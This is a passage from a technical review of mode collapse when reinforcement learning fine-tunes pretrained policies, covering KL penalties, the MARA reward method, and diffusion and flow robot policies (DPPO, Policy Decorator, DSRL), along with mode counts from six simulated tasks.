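The penalty above is a reverse KL divergence. The forward version, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$, swaps the two models. Textbooks describe reverse KL as "mode-seeking" and forward KL as "mass-covering", so several researchers blame the reverse direction for mode collapse. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls the choice a neglected key to the problem, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues similarly.

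GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the textbook rule comes from using models that are too simple for the target distribution. A single bell curve fitted to a distribution with two peaks covers one peak under reverse KL and spreads across both under forward KL. A model flexible enough to represent both peaks can match them under either form of KL.

They also show that a forward penalty leads to a different optimum,

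$$G_{\text{fwd}}(y) = \frac{\beta\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\Lambda - R(y)},$$

where the number $\Lambda$ lies above the highest reward and makes the probabilities add up to 1. This formula holds when the pretrained model can already produce a highest-scoring output. Equal rewards again preserve the pretrained ratio, so a forward penalty doesn't help a rare mode.

With unequal rewards, the forward penalty can do worse than the usual reverse penalty. Suppose the robot's left route has a reward of 1, its right route 0.9 and a collision 0, and choose $\beta$ so that 99% of attempts succeed. The left-right split is then 71:29 under the reverse penalty and 96:4 under the forward penalty. The forward penalty strongly discourages giving up any common pretrained behaviour, including collisions, so reaching 99% requires a $\beta$ of 0.020, compared with 0.21 for the reverse penalty.

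At equal $\beta$, a forward KL penalty can preserve modes better than a reverse one, though neither protects them in general. For two outputs that are equally likely under the pretrained model, with a reward gap of 0.01 and $\beta = 0.001$, the forward optimum favours the better output by 20 to 1 and the reverse optimum favours it by 22,000 to 1.

Minimising the forward divergence from the target, $\mathrm{KL}(G_\beta \,\|\, \pi)$, is a separate method, and GX-Chen and colleagues don't argue against it. Following its gradient trains the policy to imitate samples drawn from $G_\beta$. These samples are hard to obtain, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* proposes an approximation.

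### MARA: equal probability for every good output

If the usual target is lopsided, changing the reward can correct it. Two outputs are equally likely at the optimum when

$$R(y_2) - R(y_1) = \beta\,\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)\big).$$

GX-Chen and colleagues use this condition in Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA). They set a threshold $\tau$ for a good output and choose as an anchor $z$ the good output with the highest pretrained probability in the batch. The new reward is

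$$\bar R(y) = \begin{cases} R(y) & \text{if } R(y) < \tau, \\ R(z) + \beta\,\big(\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(z) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\big) & \text{if } R(y) \ge \tau. \end{cases}$$

Substituting $\bar R$ into the formula for $G_\beta$ cancels $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$, so every good output gets the same weight, $\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)\, e^{R(z)/\beta}$. In the robot example with equal rewards and $\beta = 0.2$, the left route is the anchor, so its reward stays at 1. The right route's reward rises to $1 + 0.2 \log(0.3/0.2) = 1.081$, which moves the optimal split between the routes from 60:40 to 50:50.

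MARA ignores differences in quality above the threshold $\tau$, so the choice of $\tau$ determines how much reward it gives up for variety. It also can't reward an output that the policy never samples.

In the task with the numbers 1 and 2, many MARA runs gave both about equally often and still learned the format. In a second experiment, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on everyday chat prompts, using another model's ratings as the reward. They then drew ten answers to each prompt in a separate test set and had a different model rate them. They compared MARA with GRPO and with RLOO, which judges each answer against the average of the others.

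| Model | Test reward | Distinct kinds of answer | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reward training | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 3.96 | 0.193 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA, reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA, forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The evidence for greater variety is modest. The standard errors for distinct answers are about 0.25, so only the forward version stands out. Semantic diversity, the average distance in meaning between answers, fell with every method. Ordinary training had barely reduced the number of distinct answers, so there was little collapse for MARA to prevent.

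To generate molecules, GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT and allowed 10,000 reward evaluations per run. The reward combined predicted binding to a protein, drug-likeness and whether a program could find a synthesis for the molecule. One version of the task accepted only syntheses built from amide couplings, a common type of reaction. The table gives the number of distinct molecules above each reward threshold, averaged over five runs, with standard deviations.

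| Task and threshold | REINVENT | With MARA |
|---|---|---|
| Any synthesis, 0.80 | 6,569 ± 186 | 6,834 ± 78 |
| Any synthesis, 0.85 | 1,614 ± 407 | 1,796 ± 210 |
| Amide couplings only, 0.80 | 5,433 ± 184 | 5,635 ± 249 |
| Amide couplings only, 0.85 | 1,098 ± 88 | 1,235 ± 130 |

The gains of 4% to 12% come from one setting of a REINVENT parameter. Across the three settings in the appendix, MARA was ahead in 9 of 12 comparisons. Measures of broader structural variety hardly changed. On the first task in the table, the number of well-separated structures fell from 67 to 59. MARA seems to make the search somewhat more productive, but these results don't show that it covers more families of molecules.

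### When the network cannot match the target

The argument that either divergence can recover every peak assumes a sufficiently flexible model. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, examines what happens without that assumption when rewards are 0 or 1. As $\beta$ shrinks, $G_\beta$ approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model: the pretrained model with all incorrect outputs removed and the correct ones in their original proportions. A network may be unable to represent this distribution. Training then has to choose among the policies it can represent, and for two of them, $\pi$ and $\pi'$,

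$$J_\beta(\pi') - J_\beta(\pi) = (\mu' - \mu) - \beta\,\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi' \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})\big],$$

where $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are their success rates. If $\beta$ is very small, a slight advantage in success outweighs a large loss of variety. Repeating one correct answer is easy to learn, while giving all correct answers in the right proportions can be impossible. A weak penalty therefore tends to push the network towards a few correct outputs. Dymetman presents this as a qualitative prediction and not as a guarantee.

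A small experiment illustrates the argument with sequences of three symbols, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last symbols match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are correct, and the starting model produces a correct one about 35% of the time. The policy's choice of the last symbol can depend only on the middle symbol, not the first.

| $\beta$ | Most likely sequences after training |
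|---|---|
| 0.5 | 000: 37%, the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 000: 63%, 111: 20%, 222: 14% |
| 0.1 | 000: 97% |
| 0.05 | 000: 99.3% |

The limit on the network explains only part of this collapse. A policy that is always correct can use at most three sequences, because the middle symbol must determine the first. Copying the first symbol twice gives three such sequences: 000, 111 and 222. Keeping all three succeeds as often as keeping only 000 and has a smaller KL divergence, so the policy that produces only 000 isn't the best one available, and gradient ascent must have become stuck there.

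Dymetman reports that a less restricted policy also collapsed under a weak penalty, even though it could represent the filtered model. Starting from a solution trained with a stronger penalty greatly reduced the collapse, which suggests lowering $\beta$ in stages.

Dymetman also considers minimising the forward divergence from the filtered model, which favours coverage. In the three-symbol task, the best restricted policy by this measure was correct only about 39% of the time, hardly better than the starting model. So optimising for coverage alone is not enough when the network is too limited.

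d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, combine reward training with imitation. They store one correct answer for each solution mode that the model finds and train on the stored answers with equal weight. On problems with several checkable solutions, reward training alone narrowed the range of correct solutions in 14 of 15 comparisons with Qwen2.5-3B. Adding the stored answers raised both accuracy and variety in all five problem domains and for three sizes of model. The method needs a checker that can identify the mode of each answer.

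### What carries over to diffusion policies

A language model can compute the exact probability of an answer by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. A diffusion policy can't do this for an action, because many sequences of denoising steps can lead to the same action and an exact calculation would have to include them all. The derivation of $G_\beta$ doesn't require a closed form for these probabilities, so the optimum is still valid, but the penalty is hard to compute.

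Each denoising step is a Gaussian with a known mean and variance, which offers a way round this. If both policies start from the same noise distribution and use the same $\sigma_k$, the divergence between their whole denoising sequences is

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\lVert \mu_k^{\theta} - \mu_k^{\text{ref}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2}\right].$$

This is never smaller than the divergence between the final actions, so keeping it low also keeps the actions close to the pretrained ones. But it doesn't guarantee the exact pretrained ratio of left to right. With the starting noise distribution fixed, the optimum reweights the outcomes of each noise sample separately, so the overall ratio can shift even if both sides earn the same reward. The formula also fails for flow policies that add no noise after the starting sample, because $\sigma_k$ is then zero.

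The penalty can also apply to a policy's latent variable, the hidden input from which it produces an action. *LASER* (2026) derives the same kind of optimum for this case, with a uniform reference distribution over the permitted inputs, so inputs with the same estimated return stay equally likely.

For robots, the ratio between two modes also depends on how reliable each one was before fine-tuning. A mode contains many trajectories, and the penalised optimum adds up their weights:

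$$P(\text{mode } i) \propto \sum_{\tau \in \text{mode } i} \pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)\, e^{R(\tau)/\beta}.$$

This holds for a penalty on whole trajectories in an environment without randomness. Suppose a pretrained policy goes left and right equally often, but succeeds in 90% of its attempts on the left and 10% on the right. With rewards of 0 and 1, the optimal policy approaches a 90:10 split as the penalty weakens, because it preserves the pretrained policy's proportions among successful trajectories, not among all attempts.

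MARA has a related problem because it equalises the probabilities of individual outputs, not the probabilities of modes. In the grid with 35 paths to one goal and 7 to the other, giving every path the same probability would send five times as many attempts to the first goal as to the second. Giving a robot's routes equal probability would require identifying which route each trajectory follows.

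## Diffusion policies for robots: three ways to fine-tune them

The penalties in the previous section change the training objective. With a diffusion policy, the choice of which part to change also matters. Longhini and colleagues distinguish three approaches. Direct methods retrain the denoising network itself. Residual methods freeze the network and add a correction to the actions it produces. Steering methods also freeze the network, but choose the noise it starts from. Longhini and colleagues point out that none of these approaches has an explicit mechanism for keeping several behavioural modes, so whether a mode survives depends on how each approach alters the robot's behaviour.

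### DPPO: every denoising step is an action

Policy-gradient methods need the probability of the action that the robot took, which is hard to compute for a diffusion policy. Ren and colleagues avoid the problem in their direct method, DPPO, by treating each denoising step as an action in its own right. Each step is Gaussian, so its probability is simple:

$$\log \pi_\theta(a^{k-1} \mid a^k, s) = -\frac{\lVert a^{k-1} - \mu_k \rVert^2}{2\sigma_k^2} + \text{constant}.$$

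Making a step more likely moves the mean $\mu_k$ towards the value that the policy happened to draw.

DPPO nests these steps inside the steps of the environment. The policy denoises an action through $K$ steps without any reward, the robot carries out the result, the environment returns a reward and a new state, and denoising starts again from new noise. If a robot makes 100 decisions with 20 denoising steps each, the episode becomes a chain of 2,000 small decisions. PPO then trains the policy on this chain. The step that produces $a^k$ receives the advantage

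$$\hat{A}_k = \gamma_d^{\,k}\,\big(\text{return} - V(s)\big),$$

where $V(s)$ is the estimated return from the environment state alone. The factor $\gamma_d$, usually 0.9 or 0.99, gives the early, noisier steps slightly less weight.

To make this practical, Ren and colleagues usually train only the last 10 of 20 denoising steps and freeze the earlier ones. They also keep $\sigma_k$ at or above a minimum, often 0.1, so that the robot tries enough different actions.

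Modes can disappear here much as they do in the three-outcome problem, because the more common of two successful routes gets more updates moving the denoising means towards it. DPPO has no penalty for moving away from the pretrained policy. Ren and colleagues say they don't need one, because exploration stays close enough to the demonstrations to keep the robot's movements natural. But a robot can move naturally and still have lost one of the routes, for example if it always goes left.

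The frozen early steps may protect modes to some extent. In pretraining, the network learned from noisy versions of each action,

$$a^k = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_k}\,a^0 + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_k}\,\varepsilon,$$

where $\bar\alpha_k$ falls from 1 to almost 0 as $k$ rises. Under the noise schedule that Ren and colleagues use, it is about 0.49 halfway through. If left is the action $-1$ and right is $+1$, a half-denoised action is already on its final side about 84% of the time. Training only the second half therefore starts from actions that have largely settled on a route, although the trained steps can still move them across.

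DPPO cannot easily restore a mode that the policy did not learn from imitation. In a simulated kitchen where many demonstrations completed only some of four subtasks, each training run produced a policy that completed either two or three. Ren and colleagues attribute this to modes that the pretrained policy had not learned.

Their best-known result is in furniture assembly. A policy they trained entirely in simulation attached a table leg on a real robot in 16 of 20 attempts. A policy that outputs a single Gaussian succeeded in 88% of attempts in simulation but failed in every real attempt.

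### What the Avoid study tested

Ren and colleagues also studied DPPO on Avoid, the task in which an arm crosses a table with obstacles. They took three subsets of the demonstrations, each with two distinct routes, and pretrained three kinds of policy on each subset: a diffusion policy, a single Gaussian and a mixture of Gaussians. With only two routes, the simpler policies had a fair chance of fitting the data. They inspected the pretrained policies by eye and kept those that best matched the demonstrations.

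In the first round of fine-tuning, the diffusion policy explored widely around the demonstrated routes. The single Gaussian explored with less structure, and the Gaussian mixture covered a narrower area. Ren and colleagues attribute the difference to where noise is added. A Gaussian policy adds noise to a finished action, while a diffusion policy adds some at every denoising step and then moves the action back towards the demonstrations. When they added noise only after the last denoising step, the diffusion policy's paths also became somewhat less structured.

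DPPO explored near both routes, but the study can't show whether it would keep both if both were rewarded. Only reaching the goal line by the topmost route was rewarded, so a successful policy had to abandon the other route. As intended, the policy's actions at the point where the routes part gradually converged during training.

The study gives some indirect evidence about the frozen steps. Training 15 or all 20 of the denoising steps worked best, training 10 did about as well as the single Gaussian, and training fewer did worse. This would make sense if the frozen steps still produce some attempts along the unrewarded route. But training fewer steps also limits every other change to the policy, and Ren and colleagues didn't separate the two explanations.

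The DPPO paper also describes the method as "robust to policy collapse", where "collapse" means a fall in performance. The paper tested this by adding growing random errors to the robot's actions from the fifth round of training onwards. Both Gaussian policies collapsed, while DPPO kept working if it trained at least four denoising steps.

### Policy Decorator: a small correction to each action

Yuan, Mu and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Decorator*, start from the observation that imitation policies often fail through small errors that build up. Their method freezes the pretrained policy and trains a small second network to correct it:

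$$a = a_{\text{base}} + \delta, \qquad -\alpha < \delta < \alpha.$$

The limit $\alpha$ applies to each number in the action and was between 0.03 and 0.3 in all the tasks without camera images. An untrained correction is random and could spoil delicate movements, so the probability of adding it starts at 0 and rises steadily to 1 during training. The correction network learns through soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that estimates the value of actions from stored experience and adds a bonus for randomness.

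Yuan and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated tasks, including inserting a peg with 3 mm of clearance. Their weaker set of pretrained policies succeeded in 15% to 78% of attempts, depending on the task, and the corrections raised success to nearly 100% on all eight.

They argue that a small correction usually preserves several modes. Suppose the pretrained policy chooses equally often between two bell-shaped clusters of actions, each with standard deviation $\sigma_b$, whose centres are a distance $d$ apart. An independent bell-shaped correction with standard deviation $\sigma_r$ shifts both clusters equally and widens them. The result still has two peaks if

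$$d > 2\sqrt{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_r^2}.$$

With centres at $-1$ and $+1$, $\sigma_b = 0.3$ and $\sigma_r = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 0.63, so the condition is easily met and both peaks remain. Yuan and colleagues also drew 1,000 actions in one state of a block-stacking task and found two clusters before and after the correction.

This evidence covers single actions, not whole trajectories. In some of the tasks an action is a change in the hand's position, so corrections add up. Ten corrections of 0.1 to the left move the hand as far as one full action of size 1. Once the hand is well to the left, the pretrained policy will mostly continue left without further correction. A correction too small to change the route in one step could therefore change it over several.

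The reward can encourage such pushes. If the left route is more reliable, pushing left raises the success rate. Even if both routes always succeed, the reward favours the faster one, because Yuan and colleagues use a discount of 0.97 per step or lower, which makes a success ten steps later worth at least 26% less. A tighter limit $\alpha$ reduces this risk but also restricts which errors the method can repair, and Yuan and colleagues found that too small a limit can lower final success.

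### DSRL: choosing the noise

Steering uses a denoising method that adds no fresh noise, so the starting noise $w$ completely determines the action in a given state, $a = f(s, w)$. In DSRL, the method from *Steering Your Diffusion Policy with Latent Space Reinforcement Learning* (Wagenmaker, Nakamoto and colleagues, 2025), a small steering policy chooses $w$ based on the state, and the frozen diffusion policy turns $w$ into an action. Because the diffusion policy can be treated as part of the environment, almost any reinforcement learning algorithm can train the steering policy without access to the diffusion policy's weights.

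Different noise values often produce nearly the same action, and one version of DSRL exploits this. It first learns $Q(s, a)$, an estimate of the return that follows an action. It then draws random noise values, runs each through the diffusion policy and trains a second estimate to match:

$$Q_w(s, w) \approx Q\big(s, f(s, w)\big).$$

The steering policy learns to choose noise with a high $Q_w$, including noise values that the robot has never tried. On one simulated task, the version without this step needed about twice as many samples.

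Wagenmaker and colleagues used DSRL to train a real robot arm to put a cube in a bowl. The pretrained policy, which had learned from ten demonstrations, succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts. After about 40 practice episodes, the steered policy succeeded in 9 of 10.

DSRL leaves every mode in the frozen network, but the robot may stop using some of them. For example, the earlier robot goes left in 30% of attempts, right in 20% and into the obstacle in 50%. Suppose its action and the noise are each a single number, with actions running from left to right. Denoising paths without fresh noise can't cross, so the actions keep the order of the noise values. Noise below $-0.52$ leads left, noise above $0.84$ leads right and everything between leads to a collision.

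A steering policy trained with SAC normally samples noise from a single bell curve. A curve centred on $-1.5$ with a standard deviation of 0.3 succeeds in 99.9% of attempts and always goes left. To use both routes with only 1% collisions, a single curve would need a standard deviation of about 55, far wider than the standard deviation of 1 used to train the diffusion policy. Real starting noise has many dimensions, so the modes need not lie on opposite sides of the failures. Where they do, raising the success rate pushes a single-curve steering policy towards one route, even if both earn the same reward.

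SAC's bonus for randomness is of limited help in keeping modes, because it rewards varied noise, and many noise values can lead to the same action. The loss of modes is reversible, though, since removing the steering policy restores all the original modes, along with the original failures. The same is true of removing the correction in Policy Decorator.

Steering also can't create behaviour that the diffusion policy doesn't contain. Wagenmaker and colleagues warn that a policy trained on very narrow data may offer too few behaviours to choose from, and they have no way to predict how much steering could improve a given policy.

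### Why fresh noise defeats steering

If each denoising step adds fresh noise, the same starting noise can lead to different actions. With enough fresh noise, the starting noise has no influence on the action, and researchers call such a noise schedule "memoryless". The standard way of sampling from a diffusion model is very nearly memoryless. Ideally, it exactly reverses the process that turned actions into noise during pretraining. For actions with a variance of 1, the correlation between the action and its fully noised version is $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_K}$, which designers make almost zero so that sampling can begin from pure noise. The starting noise and the sampled action are therefore almost independent.

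The robot with three outcomes shows what this means for steering:

| Starting noise | Outcome without fresh noise | Outcome with a memoryless schedule |
|---|---|---|
| $-1.5$ | Always left | 30% left, 20% right, 50% collision |
| $0$ | Always a collision | 30% left, 20% right, 50% collision |
| $1.5$ | Always right | 30% left, 20% right, 50% collision |

With the memoryless schedule, the starting noise doesn't affect the success rate, so the steering policy has nothing to learn. Wagenmaker and colleagues therefore use DDIM, a sampler that can denoise without adding fresh noise, or flow policies, which add none.

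DPPO, by contrast, needs $\sigma_k$ to be above zero, because otherwise the probability of a denoising step is unusable. When Ren and colleagues combine DPPO with DDIM, they add the full amount of fresh noise during training and none during evaluation. The deployed policy therefore chooses its routes by a different process from the one rewarded in training, so its modes need to be counted separately.

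Fresh noise also solves the problem with the KL penalty on denoising steps. The penalty's optimum reweights the outcomes of each starting noise separately, which can change the ratio of left to right. Under a memoryless schedule, which makes steering impossible, every starting noise leads to the same outcomes with the same probabilities. The reweighting is then the same for all of them, so the optimum keeps the pretrained ratio of equally rewarded routes exactly.

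### Flow policies since 2025

Flow policies suit steering as they are, but direct training with PPO needs randomness that they lack. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *ReinFlow*, supply it with a second network that learns how much noise to add at each step:

$$a^{k+1} = a^k + v_\theta(t_k, a^k, s)\,\Delta t_k + \sigma_{\theta'}(t_k, a^k, s)\,\varepsilon.$$

Here $v_\theta$ is the velocity field, and $k$ counts upwards from noise to action, as is usual for flow models. Each step is now Gaussian, so PPO can train both networks together. The noise network is discarded after training, which makes the policy deterministic again for any given starting noise.

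ReinFlow raised success rates on simulated manipulation tasks by about 40% on average and took 63% less time than DPPO across all tasks. The amount of noise had the largest effect on performance. In a test with constant noise on a simulated four-legged robot, policies trained with very little noise stayed close to their pretrained performance, while those trained with enough noise became about three times as good.

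Zhang and colleagues also tried a penalty that could help preserve modes. They started the new and pretrained policies from the same noise and penalised half the squared distance between the resulting actions. If going left is $-1$ and going right is $+1$, switching sides incurs a penalty of 2, which is 400 times the 0.005 for a correction of 0.1. They concluded that the penalty was generally unnecessary, because a simulated humanoid earned more reward as they weakened it. That test measured reward and not the number of modes, so whether the penalty helps preserve modes remains untested.

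Later work has mostly applied these ideas to large vision-language-action models, which control robots from camera images and written instructions. Yardımcı and Çoğurcu review several such methods, including $\pi_{\text{RL}}$, which adds a fixed amount of noise to each flow step, and FPO, which avoids computing the ratio of new to old action probabilities. The studies they surveyed report overall success rates, but not how success on individual tasks changes during training.

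The paper's own method varies the noise from 0.12, when a state is familiar and the robot is doing well, to 0.42, when the state is new and the robot is doing badly. None of the seven tasks collapsed in any of three runs, although overall success didn't rise above its starting level. But a task can count as not collapsed in this sense even if the robot keeps only one of its original ways of doing it.

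## Six simulated tasks: where ordinary fine-tuning lost modes and where it kept them

Counting lost modes requires tasks with known modes and a reward that every mode can earn. Longhini and colleagues used six such simulated tasks. For each, they pretrained a diffusion policy on demonstrations of several modes, then fine-tuned it with methods not designed to preserve those modes. They used a simple rule to sort the 1,024 test episodes from each of three training runs into modes.

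The four baselines were residual correction (Policy Decorator), steering (DSRL) and two versions of DPPO, which retrains the network itself. One version produces an action in two denoising steps and trains both. The other keeps DPPO's original settings and trains the last 10 of 20 steps. All four baselines used PPO with a discount factor of 0.99.

### The tasks and their modes

- Four-goal navigation has a point that moves across a plane from the centre to any of four goals. Each goal adds an identical bell-shaped peak to the reward. For fine-tuning, Longhini and colleagues rotated the goals about the centre by $\pi/8$ or $\pi/4$ (22.5 or 45 degrees), so that they no longer lay where the demonstrations led.
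- Reach has two modes. A robot arm touches a sphere behind an obstacle and can pass on either side.
- Lift also has two modes. The arm stands a peg upright and can grip it from its red or its blue side. The peg's starting position varies.
- Avoid is the course with six obstacles and 24 routes from Jia and colleagues. Any route across the finish line counts as a success, whereas Ren and colleagues rewarded only one.
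- ANYmal walking has four modes. A four-legged robot with 12 driven joints walks to one of four goals. The demonstrations come from four separately trained policies, one for each goal.
- Franka Kitchen asks an arm to complete any three of four subtasks: the microwave, the kettle, a burner and a light switch. They can come in any order, which gives $4 \times 3 \times 2 = 24$ possible sequences.

For Reach, Lift and Avoid, a motion planner supplied 1,000 demonstrations per task.

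### Modes before and after fine-tuning

The table gives the number of modes in which each policy succeeded at least 80% of the time, with the entropy of mode use in brackets. Longhini and colleagues report no "before" figures for the rotated goals, but the pretrained policy reached all four goals in their original positions.

| Task | Known modes | Before | Residual | Steering | DPPO, 2 steps | DPPO, last 10 steps |
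|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation, 22.5° | 4 | – | 4.00 (1.00) | 1.00 (0.00) | 2.33 (0.40) | 0.33 (0.00) |
| Navigation, 45° | 4 | – | 2.00 (0.59) | 0.33 (0.00) | 1.67 (0.02) | 0.00 (0.60) |
| Reach | 2 | 0.00 (0.99) | 2.00 (0.98) | 2.00 (0.97) | 2.00 (0.66) | 2.00 (0.97) |
| Lift | 2 | 0.00 (0.97) | 1.00 (0.00) | 0.67 (0.98) | 1.00 (0.05) | 1.00 (0.02) |
| Avoid | 24 | 20.00 (0.63) | 1.00 (0.00) | 2.00 (0.01) | 6.33 (0.13) | 1.00 (0.00) |
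| ANYmal walking | 4 | 0.00 (0.96) | 3.67 (0.90) | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.33 (0.09) | 1.67 (0.15) |
| Franka Kitchen | 24 | 0.00 (0.33) | 1.00 (0.00) | 1.00 (0.01) | 0.67 (0.08) | 1.00 (0.00) |

Fine-tuning raised success rates on the robot tasks. Success rose from 32% to between 93% and 100% on Reach, and from 41% to at least 98% on ANYmal. On Lift it rose from 14% to at least 99% with every method except steering, which reached 78%. The "before" column contains zeros because the pretrained policies attempted every mode on these tasks about equally often but failed too often in each to reach 80% success.

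Avoid is the clearest case of loss because the pretrained policy already succeeded in 94% of episodes, so fine-tuning could add little success to offset the lost routes. But the policy strongly favoured some routes even before reward training. Its entropy of 0.63 is equivalent to using about seven of the 24 routes equally often. The diffusion policies that Jia and colleagues trained on the original task, with four human demonstrations of each route, had entropies between 0.80 and 0.90.

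On ANYmal, residual correction kept all four goals in two runs and three in the third. Steering kept only one goal. Longhini and colleagues repeated the steering experiment with noisy sensor readings and then with one leg joint immobilised. The robot reached a goal in 100% of episodes with the noise and 98% with the immobilised joint, always the same goal.

In Franka Kitchen, the score of one mode out of 24 makes the loss look larger than it was. The pretrained policy never completed three subtasks, so fine-tuning could not have removed a complete sequence. The pretrained policy did complete two subtasks in three orders: kettle then burner, microwave then burner, and microwave then kettle. After fine-tuning with any of the four methods, the only successful order was kettle, burner, light switch. If the surviving order were random, the methods would probably have ended with different ones.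 A systematic preference is more likely, either in how often the pretrained policy started with the kettle or in how partial progress was rewarded.

Comparing the two versions of DPPO, freezing the early denoising steps did not consistently protect modes. On Reach, the version with ten frozen steps used the two sides more evenly than the version that trained every step. On Avoid, it kept one route, while the other version kept 6.33 on average. The versions also differ in how many denoising steps they use, which may have affected these results.

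### When one measure misleads

Steering had the lowest mode coverage on Lift, at 0.67 of 2, although it was the only method that still used both grips. Those grips succeeded in 78% of attempts on average, just below the 80% threshold. The other methods scored 1 of 2 because they perfected one grip and almost entirely stopped using the other.

Steering's entropy of 0.98 on Lift is also inconclusive, because Longhini and colleagues pool all episodes. Some of the entropy could come from variation in the peg's position rather than from a policy that uses both grips from the same start. The same could be true on Reach if the positions of the sphere and the obstacle vary.

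On Reach, the two-step version of DPPO used both modes, but unevenly. Its entropy of 0.66 corresponds to a split of about 83:17. The standard deviation across runs was 0.33, so some runs were much more uneven than others.

Coverage can include a mode that the policy hardly ever uses. On Avoid, Steering covered two of the 24 routes with an entropy of 0.01, which means that only about five of the 1,024 episodes followed the second route.

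A policy can also have high entropy when it fails at the task. With the goals rotated by 45 degrees, the ten-step version of DPPO had the highest entropy of the four methods, at 0.60, but it reached a goal in only 32% of episodes and covered none of the four goals.

### Why some tasks kept their modes

Longhini and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning destroys more modes as the rewarded behaviour differs more from the demonstrations and the reward becomes less equal across modes. They deliberately varied only the first of these, by rotating the navigation goals.

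Coverage fell for all four methods when the rotation increased from 22.5 to 45 degrees, most clearly for residual correction, which went from four goals to two. If the original goals lay at right angles to each other, a 45-degree rotation puts each new goal midway between two old ones. Corrections can then bend two demonstrated routes towards the same goal and leave another goal without a route.

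The other methods provide weaker evidence. The two-step version of DPPO covered seven goals in total across its three runs at 22.5 degrees and five at 45 degrees, a small difference for so few runs. Steering had already lost all but one goal at 22.5 degrees, and at 45 degrees it mostly stopped working. The frozen network had only learned to head for the old goals. Steering's success rate there was 33%, with a standard deviation of 47%, as happens when one run always succeeds and two always fail.

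A mismatch between reward and demonstrations can't be the only cause of mode loss. On Avoid, the demonstrations cross the same finish line that counts as success in fine-tuning, and most routes still disappeared.

The navigation task also shows that collapse doesn't require unequal rewards. Rotating the goals about the starting point leaves them equally far away and equally rewarded. At a rotation of 22.5 degrees, steering and two-step DPPO both reached a goal in every episode, but steering covered only one goal and two-step DPPO only 2.33. The three-outcome problem had the same result.

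Longhini and colleagues suspect that training on Avoid favoured the shorter routes because path lengths were unequal. Discounting would have that effect, but they didn't test this by equalising the lengths or changing the discount. The task may also give rewards along the way, which could partly offset the disadvantage of a long route. Unequal lengths might explain why the policy lost so many routes in Avoid, but not the losses in navigation.

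The tasks also differ in when the robot has to choose. On Reach, it commits to a side at the start, while on Avoid it makes many of its choices later. An early choice might be easier to preserve because the rest of the movement follows from it, but most methods lost modes in navigation, where the first movements also largely determine the goal. Reach is also simpler, and Longhini and colleagues suggest that a diffusion policy's own exploration was enough to improve both sides. These experiments can't separate the effect of choosing early from that of simplicity, because no two tasks differ in only one of them.

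### A second test, with the goals left in place

Longhini and colleagues did not report fine-tuning with unrotated navigation goals, so their results don't show how many modes would disappear if the reward matched the demonstrations exactly. *Lagrangian Perturbation Diffusion Steering* (Simsir and Oguz, 2026) reports a similar test, also with four equally rewarded goals at equal distances from the start. The pretrained policy already reached all four. DSRL collapsed to one goal immediately, and DPPO settled on some of the goals during training. On Avoid, DSRL again ended up on one dominant path. These results come from plotted trajectories rather than mode counts, but they agree with Longhini and colleagues' results and suggest that modes can disappear even when the goals don't change.

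Simsir and Oguz measured the entropy of individual actions in a task where a simulated hand manipulates a pen. Entropy fell under DSRL but stayed close to its original level under DPPO. This is consistent with DPPO's loss of routes in other tasks, because varied actions can produce the same overall behaviour.

Their own method, LP-DS, limits how far steering can move the noise. It starts from ordinary random noise $\varepsilon$ and adds a learned shift,

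$$w = \varepsilon + \Delta(s, \varepsilon), \qquad \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \Delta(s, \varepsilon) \rVert^2 \le \delta.$$

With $\delta$ at 0.01 or 0.05, the policy reached several of the four goals, but at 0.1 it reached only one. One possible reason is that the limit applies to the average over all states, so training can change the policy a lot at the few decisions that determine the goal if it changes little everywhere else.

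Simsir and Oguz set $\delta$ to 0.35 in most of their performance tests and found that values above 0.1 generally worked well. These high-performing settings were above the value at which their four-goal policy lost its modes, though a given value may not have the same effect in different tasks. On Avoid, too, the policy kept several routes at 0.01 and 0.05 but concentrated on a narrower set at 0.3.

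### How the baselines differ from the published methods

All the mode counts come from simulation, where it is easy to run 1,024 episodes and identify the mode of each. Both groups were also comparing these baselines with their own methods, and a baseline's inventors might have tuned it differently.

The tuning probably helped residual correction keep modes. Longhini and colleagues adjusted the size of the corrections to balance task success against staying close to the original actions, and they credit small corrections for the method's good results in navigation. However, they trained it with PPO, whereas Yuan and colleagues used SAC and introduced the corrections gradually.

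The steering baseline differs more from its original. Wagenmaker and colleagues trained DSRL with SAC or a related method, reusing stored experience for usually at least 20 updates per environment step. They also bounded each component of the noise, usually at a value between 1 and 3. The baseline instead uses PPO, which learns only from recent attempts and then discards them. This is a legitimate form of DSRL, which doesn't depend on a particular algorithm, but DSRL's published results didn't come from this version.

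Simsir and Oguz also saw DSRL collapse, which makes PPO less likely to be the whole explanation. Their set-up may differ from the published one too. In a test with HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, they let the noise vector reach a length of 100, whereas the bound Wagenmaker and colleagues used for that robot would have limited it to about 7.

Another likely cause of the collapse is that Longhini and colleagues' steering policy draws its noise from a single Gaussian distribution. Replacing PPO with SAC would not remove this cause, because a policy trained with SAC normally does the same.

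## Learning distinct behaviours before any task reward

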